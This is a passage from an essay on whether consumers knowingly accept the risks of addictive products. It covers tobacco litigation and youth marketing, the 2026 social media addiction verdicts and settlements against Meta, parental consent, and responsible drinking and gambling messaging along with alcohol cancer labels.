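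Courts have hesitated to treat addiction as an injury, partly because users expose themselves to the danger voluntarily. In 1991 the Texas Supreme Court rejected a claim over alcohol addiction because the risk was common knowledge. But the objection that users chose the risk confuses whether a person is injured with who should pay. A worker who loses a finger through his own carelessness is still injured, even if his employer doesn't have to pay for it.

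The largest attempt to have addiction itself treated as an injury was a class action that smokers filed against tobacco companies in Louisiana in March 1994. About sixty law firms each contributed $100,000 to it. Dianne Castano, whose late husband had smoked, and the other plaintiffs claimed to represent some 90 million people. They said the companies had hidden that nicotine was addictive and manipulated its level to keep people smoking. Because they sued only over addiction, they did not have to prove that cigarettes had caused any particular person's cancer. They also proposed that a single jury decide for the whole class whether the companies' deception ruled out a "personal choice" defense.

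A trial judge let the class action decide whether the companies had acted wrongfully and how to set punitive damages. He excluded causation, reliance, compensation for each smoker and the companies' defenses because these depended too much on the individual. In May 1996 a federal appeals court stopped the class action. In *Castano v. American Tobacco Co*, Judge Smith (1996) wrote that state laws differed too much, including on whether assumption of risk was a complete defense. The smokers had also known different things about the dangers and started for different reasons. No American court had tried a claim for addiction as an injury, so nobody could tell how much of each trial would be about the companies and how much about the smoker. Kearns (1999), in *Statewide Tobacco Class Actions*, also considers class actions unsuited to addiction claims because so many of the questions are individual.

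Smith wanted individual trials to come first and thought smokers could afford them because damages might be large. The record gave little reason for such confidence, since Rose Cipollone's lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money before giving up.

Lawyers then filed similar class actions state by state, but most failed. One exception was *Scott v. American Tobacco*, in which a Louisiana jury ordered the companies in 2004 to pay for a program to help smokers quit. After years of appeals, the courts set the amount at about $241 million. The program was only for Louisiana smokers who had started before September 1988.

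People who sue individually over addictive products still face jurors who blame them. Engstrom and Rabin found that at least 5,000 people joined the first wave of suits over opioid painkillers, from 2001 to 2013. They knew of no individual who had beaten Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, at trial or in a pretrial ruling, although some plaintiffs won a large settlement in 2007. They attribute this poor record to the cost of the cases and to a strong American belief in personal responsibility, which counts against anyone who knowingly smoked or misused pills. State governments did better against the tobacco companies partly because they could not be blamed for smoking. But Engstrom and Rabin point out that suits by states do not compensate the people who became addicted.

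Keating thinks the law is partly to blame for these verdicts because it does not recognize addiction as a harm, which leaves jurors to see the injustice for themselves. Some jurors now see it. According to another review on Jotwell, a California jury recently held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that addicted a user.

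## Can children consent to hazardous products that are marketed to them?

The user in that case began watching YouTube when she was six. Most smokers also started as minors. The informed-choice defense requires a consumer who was competent to choose, so a company whose customers start young has to rely either on the decisions they made as children or on their later decisions as adults.

### Why a child's consent counts for less

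In the United States, people under 18 can back out of most contracts. When a child's carelessness contributes to an injury, courts usually compare the child with a careful child of the same age and experience, not with a careful adult. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person too young to understand a danger does not assume the risk.

Age is only a rough guide to competence. In the English case *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), which concerned contraception, the House of Lords held that a girl under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she fully understands what it involves. A tobacco company could fairly ask why a girl who can make that decision can't decide to smoke. One difference is that her doctor must act in her interest and check that she understands, while a tobacco company profits from her consent whether or not she understands.

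Older teenagers often reason well but have less self-control than adults. In *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?*, Steinberg, Cauffman and colleagues (2009) tested 935 people aged 10 to 30. By about 16, participants did roughly as well as adults on tests of basic thinking skills, but impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept improving for years afterwards. A sixteen-year-old might answer Viscusi's survey questions as well as her father and still accept a cigarette because her friends are watching.

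The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them, and that someone can violate those rights early by closing off her later choices. A product that leaves a fifteen-year-old dependent for decades does this, even if she knew what she wanted when she started using it. Adults are entitled to make choices that bind their later selves, but a child is not yet.

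### Most smokers started young

According to the surgeon general's 2012 report, *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults*, 88 percent of adult daily smokers had tried their first cigarette by age 18, and 99 percent had by age 26. If the first decision to smoke is the one that matters, most of these smokers made it before the law considered them competent to do so.

Tobacco companies can argue that smoking one cigarette at 15 doesn't commit anyone to continuing. Many people who first smoked as minors did not smoke daily until later, and as adults they spent decades buying packs that carried warnings. This is a good argument for a smoker who became dependent at 20. But a smoker who was already dependent when she turned 18 never decided as an adult to start, and could only decide whether to quit.

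She might still have accepted the addiction as a teenager if she knew how hard quitting would be. Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey that Slovic cited in his article on adolescents, asked high school seniors whether they expected to be smoking in five years, and surveyed them again five or six years later. Among those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 60 percent had expected to quit but only 30 percent had, and 44 percent were smoking more. Among those who had smoked at least a pack a day, 32 percent had expected to quit and 13 percent had.

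In both groups, about twice as many people expected to quit as actually did. But most of the heavy smokers correctly expected to keep smoking. They come closest to having accepted their dependence, though at a pack a day they were probably already dependent.

### Replacement smokers

Cigarette companies knew their future depended on young people. In 1973 Claude Teague, a research manager at R.J. Reynolds, wrote a memorandum about new brands for the "youth market". He noted that beginners find the physical effects of smoking unpleasant, so a company has to give them other reasons to start, such as fitting in with a group. A Philip Morris researcher wrote in 1981 that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer".

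The companies said they advertised to persuade adult smokers to change brands. Some of their documents support this, since they refer to "younger adult smokers" aged 18 to 24, who could buy cigarettes legally. But in a 1984 report, R.J. Reynolds called this group the only source of "replacement smokers" and also wrote that only 31 percent of smokers start after 18. A company that needed replacements could not find enough of them among adults. Judge Kessler found that the companies had deliberately marketed to people under 21.

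### Joe Camel

R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel cigarettes in the United States with a cartoon camel, known as Joe Camel or Old Joe, in 1988. Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues (1991), in *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, tested whether young children associated the character with cigarettes. They showed 229 children at preschools in Georgia 22 logos, for both children's and adults' products, and asked them to match each logo to one of 12 products pictured on a game board. About 30 percent of the three-year-olds and 91 percent of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel with a cigarette. The six-year-olds recognized Joe Camel about as well as they recognized the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse.

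The experiment measured recognition, and a child can recognize a cigarette advertisement without wanting to smoke. Six-year-olds also don't buy cigarettes, so evidence about teenagers bears more directly on the company's responsibility. *RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children* (DiFranza, Richards et al., 1991), published in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, estimated that Camel's share of smokers under 18 had risen from 0.5 percent before the campaign to 32.8 percent. The two figures came from different surveys of different groups, so the true increase may have been smaller. They also don't measure how many of those teenagers would otherwise have smoked another brand.

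In 1991, Janet Mangini, a San Francisco lawyer, sued R.J. Reynolds over the campaign under consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair or deceptive trade practices. She argued that the advertisements encouraged illegal sales to minors. Because she was not seeking damages for a smoker's illness, the company could not reply that the smoker had known the risk. It argued that the federal labeling law blocked the suit. In *Mangini v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1994), the California Supreme Court rejected that argument because the duty not to encourage illegal sales to minors was not based on smoking and health.

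R.J. Reynolds retired Joe Camel in July 1997 and settled with Mangini and several California cities and counties that September. It paid $10 million and released internal documents about young smokers. In 2007 the California Supreme Court overruled its *Mangini* decision because the U.S. Supreme Court had since read the labeling law more broadly.

By then the companies had accepted limits by contract. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and not to target people under 18, directly or indirectly. The agreement banned cartoons in cigarette advertising, most outdoor and transit advertisements, clothing with brand names, and payments to show cigarettes in films. It allowed free samples only where no minors could be present.

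Magazine advertising remained legal. King and Siegel (2001), in *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines*, found that advertisements for the brands most popular with young smokers still reached more than 80 percent of young Americans in 2000, an average of 17 times each.

### Juul

Juul Labs launched its e-cigarette in 2015 with colorful advertisements showing young models. One cartridge held about as much nicotine as a pack of cigarettes. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of American high school students who had used any e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7 to 27.5 percent, according to the National Youth Tobacco Survey. *Recognition, use and perceptions of JUUL among youth and young adults* (Willett, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), a survey of people aged 15 to 24, found that only 37 percent of recent Juul users knew that the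 product always contained nicotine.

Juul said it had meant its product for adult smokers who wanted an alternative to cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration gave that argument some support in July 2025, when it authorized the tobacco and menthol versions after finding that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people. But it can still be wrong to advertise a product that suits adult smokers to teenagers who have never smoked. Juul agreed in 2022 to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and territories, and in 2023 to pay another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. The settlements restricted its marketing to young people, and the company admitted no wrongdoing.

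### K.G.M. v. Meta

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, is a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and the companies behind YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. She said their products had addicted her as a child and contributed to her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that she started using Instagram at nine, while Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives the age as 11. Instagram's minimum age was 13.

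A federal law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design. They criticized infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new posts, as well as autoplay, notifications and filters that beautify a user's face. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led her to other people's posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) ruled before the trial that a feature that drove a user to keep watching could still be a cause of harm. The same posts might have been easier to leave if the feed had a natural stopping point, although Meta was partly right, because nobody would scroll endlessly through posts that didn't interest them.

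The jury saw internal documents about children. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint*, describes others:

- A slide deck for 2017 listed "under 13s" as a "big bet" and set a goal of increasing the time they spent.
- A 2018 presentation showed that people who joined Facebook at 11 were four times as likely to stay as those who joined at 20.
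- Another document suggested that a new teenage user was worth spending $100 to $200 to acquire.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had moved away from maximizing time spent, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. His question is a simple form of the informed-choice defense because it treats continued use as evidence that the product is good for the user. Kaley's testimony suggested another explanation. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports her saying that some of what happened to her online made her feel bad, but being away from social media felt worse.

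Meta's main defense concerned Kaley's home life. Its lawyers said that her father had left when she was three, that her medical records described emotional and physical abuse, and that she had lived through her sister's eating disorder and hospitalization. They argued that she would have struggled without Instagram and had sometimes found comfort there. A therapist who had treated her since 2020 testified that she had never diagnosed an addiction to social media, but believed social media had contributed to Kaley's problems. YouTube's lawyers said that YouTube was more like television than social media, and that Kaley had watched its endless feed of short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

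This evidence could have defeated the claim if it had persuaded jurors that Instagram and YouTube made little difference. But Kuhl told them that a company could not escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial cause of the harm.

On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent by ten votes to two. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70 percent responsible and YouTube 30 percent, so Meta owed $4.2 million of the total and YouTube owed $1.8 million.

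The jury could not assign Kaley or her parents a share of the fault. The *Verdict Form* for damages listed only Meta and YouTube, whose percentages had to add up to 100. The jurors heard a great deal about her family, but this was evidence about what had caused her problems. The *Cipollone* jury, by contrast, had been able to put most of the responsibility on the user, and did.

The jurors did consider whether users knew about the danger. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, they found that the company knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize it. This amounts to rejecting a common knowledge defense for Instagram. But the finding concerns Kaley's childhood, and it may not help people who start using Instagram after years of publicity about these cases.

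On June 9, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. According to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), she found ample evidence for the verdict and ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta filed notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13.

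The next Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection with an 18-year-old from Mississippi known as K.D.B., according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then settled with her and with a 16-year-old girl, ending the trial.

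### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

On March 24, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The state had sued under its consumer protection law. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. On August 6 a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to change its platforms and to pay another $567 million to reduce that harm.

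Arguments about a user's own choices carry much less weight when a state is suing, as in the states' tobacco suits. Meta had a different defense. According to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026), it argued that it could not have misled anyone about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognized psychiatric condition. Cigarette companies made a similar argument about the word "addictive," and Meta's has the same weakness, because a parent who wonders whether her daughter will find it hard to stop using social media isn't asking about a diagnosis.

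A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18. Four states accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws, and 29 accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In the trial's second week, Meta settled with 48 states and the District of Columbia. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida's attorney general rejected the deal as too lenient. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Meta denied wrongdoing and that the judge approved the settlement.

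News reports valued the deal at about $12 billion to $18 billion because they counted different payments. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives most of the breakdown.

| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $12.19 billion | What Meta must pay over ten years, whatever its rivals do |
| About $16.7 billion | The most Meta could pay for the social media claims |
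| About $17.1 billion | The same maximum, plus $459 million for separate privacy claims |
| About $18 billion | All of the above, plus up to $1 billion for Texas under a separate agreement |

Meta owes the full amount only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make their own payments. It will pay the guaranteed $12.19 billion over ten years, at about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

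The changes to the product may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, block them overnight by default, silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. These terms change the features that make the apps hard to stop using, whereas the tobacco settlement mostly restricted advertising. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, objected that the deal lets Meta define harm. He said that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be bad for you (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*).

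### Can parents consent instead?

If a child can't consent, perhaps her parents can consent for her. They already decide whether she has an operation or plays tackle football, and an adult usually buys her phone. Google's lawyer told the Los Angeles jury that YouTube had offered parental controls for years, and that users ultimately control their devices. The August settlement also relies on parents, since only they can lift the two-hour limit.

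But a parent who decides for a child also has to know the risk. Before the Los Angeles trial, the companies did not dispute that Kaley's mother had learned of the dangers from a *60 Minutes* program, long after her daughter had started using the apps. Neither mother nor daughter had seen a warning about Instagram's safety. The mother testified that she "would have never given" Kaley a phone if she had known. The lawsuit gave her a reason to say so, but a company that gave no warning has a weak basis for arguing that she would have ignored one.

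Even an informed parent's permission cannot satisfy the fourth of the five conditions, because the parent does not bear the risk. A parent's authority comes from a duty to act for the child's good, and it has limits. For example, a shop cannot lawfully sell cigarettes to a ten-year-old even with a parent's signed permission.

Courts disagree about how far this authority extends to waivers. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), a mother had signed away her twelve-year-old son's right to sue a skate park, and he later broke his leg there. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the waiver, partly because the park was better able than the family to prevent injuries and insure against them. California courts have enforced similar waivers. But a skate park's dangers are fairly obvious to a parent, and Kaley's mother had not signed anything comparable about addiction.

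Companies have a better argument that careless parents should share the blame. A parent who knows that her nine-year-old scrolls until three in the morning and does nothing has failed the child. In *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* (2026), a California appeals court ruled that a jury should have been allowed to assign part of the fault to the plaintiff's parents when dividing damages for harms such as emotional distress. If other courts apply this to social media, companies could owe less in some cases. But this rule divides damages among the parties at fault, and does not treat the parents' carelessness as the child's consent.

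### Do age limits put underage use outside the company's responsibility?

A company may say that it banned the youngest users and that they lied to get in. This is sometimes a complete answer. A shopkeeper who sells beer to a seventeen-year-old with a convincing fake driver's license has done little wrong. Checking everyone's age online is also harder than checking a license at a counter, and critics of the August settlement worry that users will lose their privacy and anonymity if checks become stricter.

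A company can use its ban on children as a defense only if it doesn't want them as customers. A shopkeeper who tracks how much beer seventeen-year-olds buy and sets a target for next year can't defend himself by pointing to a sign that bans underage sales. Meta's 2017 slides included a goal of increasing use by children under 13, while Instagram's terms excluded them. Part of this may have an innocent explanation, because in December of that year Meta launched Messenger Kids, an app for that age group with parental controls. The finding that people who joined Facebook at 11 tended to stay is harder to explain that way, since Facebook also had a minimum age of 13.

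Product law requires companies to plan for foreseeable uses of their products, including uses the instructions forbid. The jury in Kaley's case had to decide whether Instagram was dangerous when a minor used it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and a company that tracks its eleven-year-old users can foresee that children that age will use its product. Kaley had not read Instagram's terms before opening her accounts, as anyone would expect of a child.

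The age limit would not have settled her case even if Meta had enforced it perfectly. It would have kept her off Instagram only until she was 13, five years before she could sign most binding contracts.

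## What do responsible drinking and gambling messages ask of consumers?

The makers of alcohol and gambling products usually argue about how their customers behave rather than whether they were competent to choose, since adults can sign binding contracts, buy whiskey and place bets. Their advertisements advise people to "drink responsibly" or to stop betting "when the fun stops". The companies thus use the informed-choice defense as marketing, by supplying some information and leaving customers responsible for staying in control.

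Alcohol companies promoted responsible consumption before gambling companies did. American distillers adopted a voluntary advertising code within months of the end of Prohibition, and Anheuser-Busch has promoted responsible drinking since 1982, with slogans such as "know when to say when". Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues (2015), in *Extending the RENO Model*, trace responsible gambling programs to the alcohol industry's example. They are leading defenders of such programs, but acknowledge that both industries started their responsibility programs partly to avoid government regulation.

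The advertisements seldom explain what "responsibly" means. Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) studied alcohol advertisements that ran in American magazines from 2008 to 2010. They found a responsibility message in 87 percent of them, but none of the messages defined responsible drinking.

Researchers have at least tried to define responsible gambling. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* summarizes a definition that Hing and others based partly on a survey of 107 experts. By this definition, a responsible gambler spends only what she can afford, keeps gambling in balance with the rest of her life, understands the odds, controls herself, plays for fun rather than for money, and avoids harm.

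These requirements are demanding, and the last one makes the definition partly circular, because anyone harmed by gambling has by that definition failed to gamble responsibly, whatever the company did. The definition also requires self-control, which addicted gamblers have less of.

### The Reno model

The most influential account of responsible gambling is the Reno model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. According to Hancock and Smith (2017) in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV*, the model assumes that gambling is a legal form of recreation whose social benefits exceed its costs, and that it may harm a small number of players. It leaves the final decision to gamble to the individual, who needs to know how the games work and what can happen. It also holds that companies must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people, but that protective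 measures should not spoil everyone else's enjoyment.

In a 2011 paper, the same three researchers and others came close to the language of assumption of risk, arguing that players "assume the burden of gambling responsibly" once they know what an activity involves.

Hancock and Smith accept that gamblers bear some responsibility, but object that the responsible gambling model gives companies little to do beyond supplying information, and so draws attention away from the product. In 2010, for example, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended limiting bets on gambling machines to A$1 per button press, but governments did not adopt the limit. It would have protected players whether or not they understood the odds, including players too absorbed in the machine to think about them.

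Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, who created the model, reply that critics have misread it. They argue that individuals can be responsible for the decision to gamble without being responsible for everything that follows, and that the model also gives duties to governments and companies. This is a fair reading of the 2004 assumptions, but less so of the 2011 paper. All three have disclosed funding from lotteries and other gambling businesses, which does not make them wrong but helps explain why critics distrust them.

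Many companies do not meet even the model's standard. In two studies, researchers posed as customers and asked casinos for information about gambling safely. They concluded in *Accessing Responsible Gambling Information from Casinos* that most operators had not met their legal or social responsibility to protect customers.

### Do the slogans work?

In 2014 four of Britain's largest bookmakers founded the Senet Group, which launched the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop" the next year. In the original design, the word "FUN" was larger than the final "STOP" (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, 2021). The group changed the sizes in June 2015. In 2018 Britain's advertising regulator rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm.

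In *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested the slogan in three online experiments. They gave British gamblers money they could bet, and paid them whatever they did not bet plus any winnings. Only some of the gamblers saw the slogan.

- In the first experiment, 506 people could accept or reject a series of football bets. Those who saw the slogan accepted 41.3 percent of the bets and the others accepted 37.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
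- In the second, about 1,500 people could play online roulette. Those who saw the slogan in its usual yellow bet slightly more of their money than those who saw no slogan.
- In the third, 1,003 people could again bet on football, and the slogan made no clear difference.

The evidence that the slogan increased betting is weak, but none of the experiments showed that it reduced it.

In October 2021 most of the British gambling industry switched to the slogan "Take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the slogan in *Evaluation of the "take time to think" safer gambling message*. Their 2,278 participants earned £5 by typing scrambled letters and could then bet it on roulette. One group saw no message, another saw the slogan on the screen throughout, and a third also had to close a pop-up of it before playing. The slogan had no credible effect on how much of their money people bet,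 how fast they played, how many times they spun the wheel or whether they asked for information about getting help.

These sessions were short and the stakes were small, and the roulette experiment could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. A slogan might also work slowly, over years. But a company that offers it as protection should have some evidence that it works.

Better messages may have a slightly larger effect. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a simulated betting site. New messages that presented safety tools as normal for everyone raised the share who intended to take a protective step from 21.1 to 24.5 percent. These messages did not do significantly better than a clear message adapted from a real company's website. The participants were betting imaginary money, and the researchers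 treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen in practice.

### Limits and odds

Betting companies also let customers limit what they deposit or lose. This is a better idea than a slogan, because a gambler can set the limit while calm and the software can enforce it later. Gruber and Köszegi's smoker needs something similar, a way to hold herself on Monday to the plan she made on Sunday. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* describes a small laboratory study of 72 people in which reminders helped slot machine players keep to limits they had already set.

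But a voluntary limit works only if the gambler chooses a low one. Shaffer and colleagues warn that people may set very high limits and then gamble until they reach them. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) studied about 4,300 Finnish online slot players and prompted a random subset to set a deposit limit. The prompted players were more likely to set one than the others, but they did not lose less money.

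Companies could at least make the odds clear, but Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022) found in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* that British gambling companies mostly gave the required information in small type, in a confusing format and on obscure help screens.

The usual figure is confusing even in large type. When a game "returns 96 percent to players," the company keeps an average of 4 percent of each bet, not of the money a player arrives with. A player who starts with £100 and keeps betting everything that comes back can expect to have about £66 after ten rounds and £13 after fifty. Someone who expects to go home with £96 has misunderstood the risk, and the company could prevent the mistake with one sentence of explanation.

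### What the alcohol industry said about cancer

In *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (2018), Petticrew and colleagues examined what 27 industry-funded organizations around the world told the public about cancer, often under the heading of responsible drinking. Some of the same researchers summarize the tactics they found in *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*. Organizations denied or left out the evidence that alcohol raises the risk of cancer, misrepresented the risk, or turned the discussion to other causes. They often used these tactics when discussing breast cancer, which moderate drinking makes more likely.

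Drinkaware, a British charity funded by alcohol companies, objected to being included in the study. In *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018) argued that the study had ignored much of the site's content and how prominently it presented alcohol as a risk. Their objection was reasonable in principle, because readers see a whole page rather than a single sentence. But *The Perils of Partnership* reports that shortly before a joint campaign with Drinkaware, the head of Public Health England, the government's own health agency, pressed the charity to say that alcohol causes cancer rather than contributes to it.

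In January 2025 the U.S. surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory that called alcohol the country's third leading preventable cause of cancer, after tobacco and obesity. It linked alcohol to about 100,000 cancer cases and 20,000 deaths a year. The advisory cited a 2019 survey in which only 45 percent of Americans recognized alcohol as a risk factor for cancer, compared with 89 percent for tobacco.

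The advisory also estimated that about 11.3 of every 100 women who have less than one drink a week will develop breast cancer during their lives, compared with 13.1 of those who have one drink a day and 15.3 of those who have two. Many sensible people would accept an extra 1.8 chances in 100 for the pleasure of a daily glass of wine. That supports the industry's view that moderate drinking can be a reasonable choice, but women need to know about the risk to weigh it.

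### The fight over cancer labels

In November 2017, researchers in Canada's Yukon territory began putting bright labels on bottles and cans at the government liquor store in Whitehorse, including one that read "Alcohol can cause cancer". About a month later, after industry groups objected, the territory's government halted the study because it feared the cost of a lawsuit. The study resumed in 2018 with labels showing standard drink sizes and drinking guidelines, but without the cancer label. Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020) later estimated that per-person sales of labeled products had fallen by about 6.6 percent. Because of the halt, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop the cancer warning caused.

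*News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* counted the industry's arguments in news coverage of the Yukon study and of a labeling bill in Ireland. The most common argument, mentioned 43 times, was that the cancer warning was inaccurate, misleading or unproven. The industry also argued that other measures would work better, that alcohol has health benefits, and that the link with cancer was too complicated for a label.

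This last argument has some merit. "Alcohol can cause cancer" gives no idea of the size of the risk or the amount of alcohol involved, and Viscusi's surveys suggest that people can greatly overestimate a danger they have often heard about. In the trade press article *Alcohol cancer labels*, Bruce-Gardyne (2026) asks whether such labels are meant to inform drinkers or to scare them into drinking less. But the natural remedy would be to make the warning more precise. In its submissions on the Irish law, the industry instead preferred QR codes, which shoppers have to scan with a phone to read the information. *Labelling the debate*, an analysis of those submissions, cites research showing that most customers do not use them.

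Ireland signed its alcohol labelling rules into law in 2023. They require labels to warn of liver disease and of "a direct link between alcohol and fatal cancers". The rules were due to take effect in May 2026, but in July 2025 the government postponed them to September 2028, citing concerns about trade. According to Vinetur's *Alcohol Action Ireland says industry report seeks to derail Irish warning labels* (2026), the campaign group Alcohol Action Ireland fears that moving the dispute to Brussels could put the law on hold.

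Some drinks in Irish shops already have warning labels. McCarthaigh (2026), in *Irish consumers influenced to buy less or no alcohol*, reports that 25 percent of shoppers who noticed the warnings said they had bought less alcohol, or none, on that trip because of them. The figure is self-reported, and people who notice a warning may already be worried. But if the figure is even roughly right, the labels gave some people information that affected their choice.

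The American alcohol label dates from a 1988 law. It warns about pregnancy and driving and adds that alcohol "may cause health problems", without mentioning cancer. As Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy recommended adding a cancer warning, but only Congress can change the wording, and the same law prevents states from requiring other health warnings on bottles and cans.

### Is the danger of alcohol common knowledge?

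Alcohol companies have long argued in court that everyone knows alcohol is dangerous. In *Garrison v. Heublein* (1982), a man sued the maker of Smirnoff vodka over injuries he blamed on twenty years of drinking it. A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against him. It held that the dangers of alcohol were so widely known that the maker had no duty to warn of them and that the vodka, like the good whiskey in comment i, was not unreasonably dangerous.

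Five years later, in *Hon v. Stroh Brewery Co.* (1987), another federal appeals court considered the narrower question of whether people knew the risks of moderate drinking. William Hon had drunk two or three cans of beer a night, about four nights a week, for six years. He died of pancreatitis at 26, and his widow sued Stroh, the brewer. Her medical expert blamed the beer and said the public did not know that such moderate drinking could kill. The court sent the case back for trial because people might know that heavy drinking ruins the body without knowing that the amount Hon drank could.

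*Hon* is the better decision, because a person can know one danger of a product without knowing another. Its reasoning fits cancer well, since fewer than half of Americans knew in 2019 that alcohol is linked to cancer. But a drinker with breast cancer would still have trouble proving that alcohol caused it. Courts usually require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm. By the surgeon general's figures, among women who have one drink a day, only about 1.8 of every 13.1 cases, or roughly one in seven, would not have happened without the drinking. Smokers rarely had this problem, because cigarettes cause most of the lung cancer in smokers. For moderate drinkers, a label may therefore be the only practical protection.

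### Who loses the money?

The industry's best argument is that most of its customers are fine. Most people who drink have no serious problem with alcohol, and *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* puts problem gambling at between 0.1 and 3.4 percent of the population in Europe. A man who loses £10 on a football match may feel that the excitement was worth the money. Strict limits would restrict him to protect someone else. If he knows the odds and can stop, the five conditions support leaving him alone.

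This is a strong argument against banning gambling, but a weaker defense of how gambling companies make their money, because they earn much of it from a small number of people.

In *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2020), a House of Lords committee reported that 60 percent of the British industry's profits came from the 5 percent of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. If so, the industry made about 28 times as much, on average, from each of these gamblers as from each of the others. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a study of more than 700,000 American online gamblers, in which the 3 percent who lost the most provided almost half of net revenue. Alcohol revenue is also concentrated, though less so. Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) estimated that the 4 percent of England's population who drank at harmful levels accounted for 23 percent of it.

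Heavy spending does not prove that someone has lost control. Many businesses depend on a few big customers, and a rich man can lose £50,000 without hardship. The American study ranks people by how much they lost, so some of its 3 percent may just be rich. The Lords' figure is more troubling because it concerns people with signs of a problem.

If that figure is right, free choice justifies most of the bets but not most of the profits. Companies would also have little reason to want their slogans to work, since a gambler who stopped when the fun stopped might be among their best customers.

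### Gamblers in court

In 2006 Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, followed the advice of responsible gambling messages and asked the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his telephone bets for six months. Its staff agreed but did not do so, and he lost about £2 million. In 2008 a judge held that William Hill had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves, but that it owed Calvert a duty of care once it had agreed to exclude him, and had breached that duty. He still recovered nothing, because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

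This may be a sound reason to refuse damages, like the tobacco companies' argument about smokers who would have smoked anyway, but it does not show consent, which Calvert had withdrawn.

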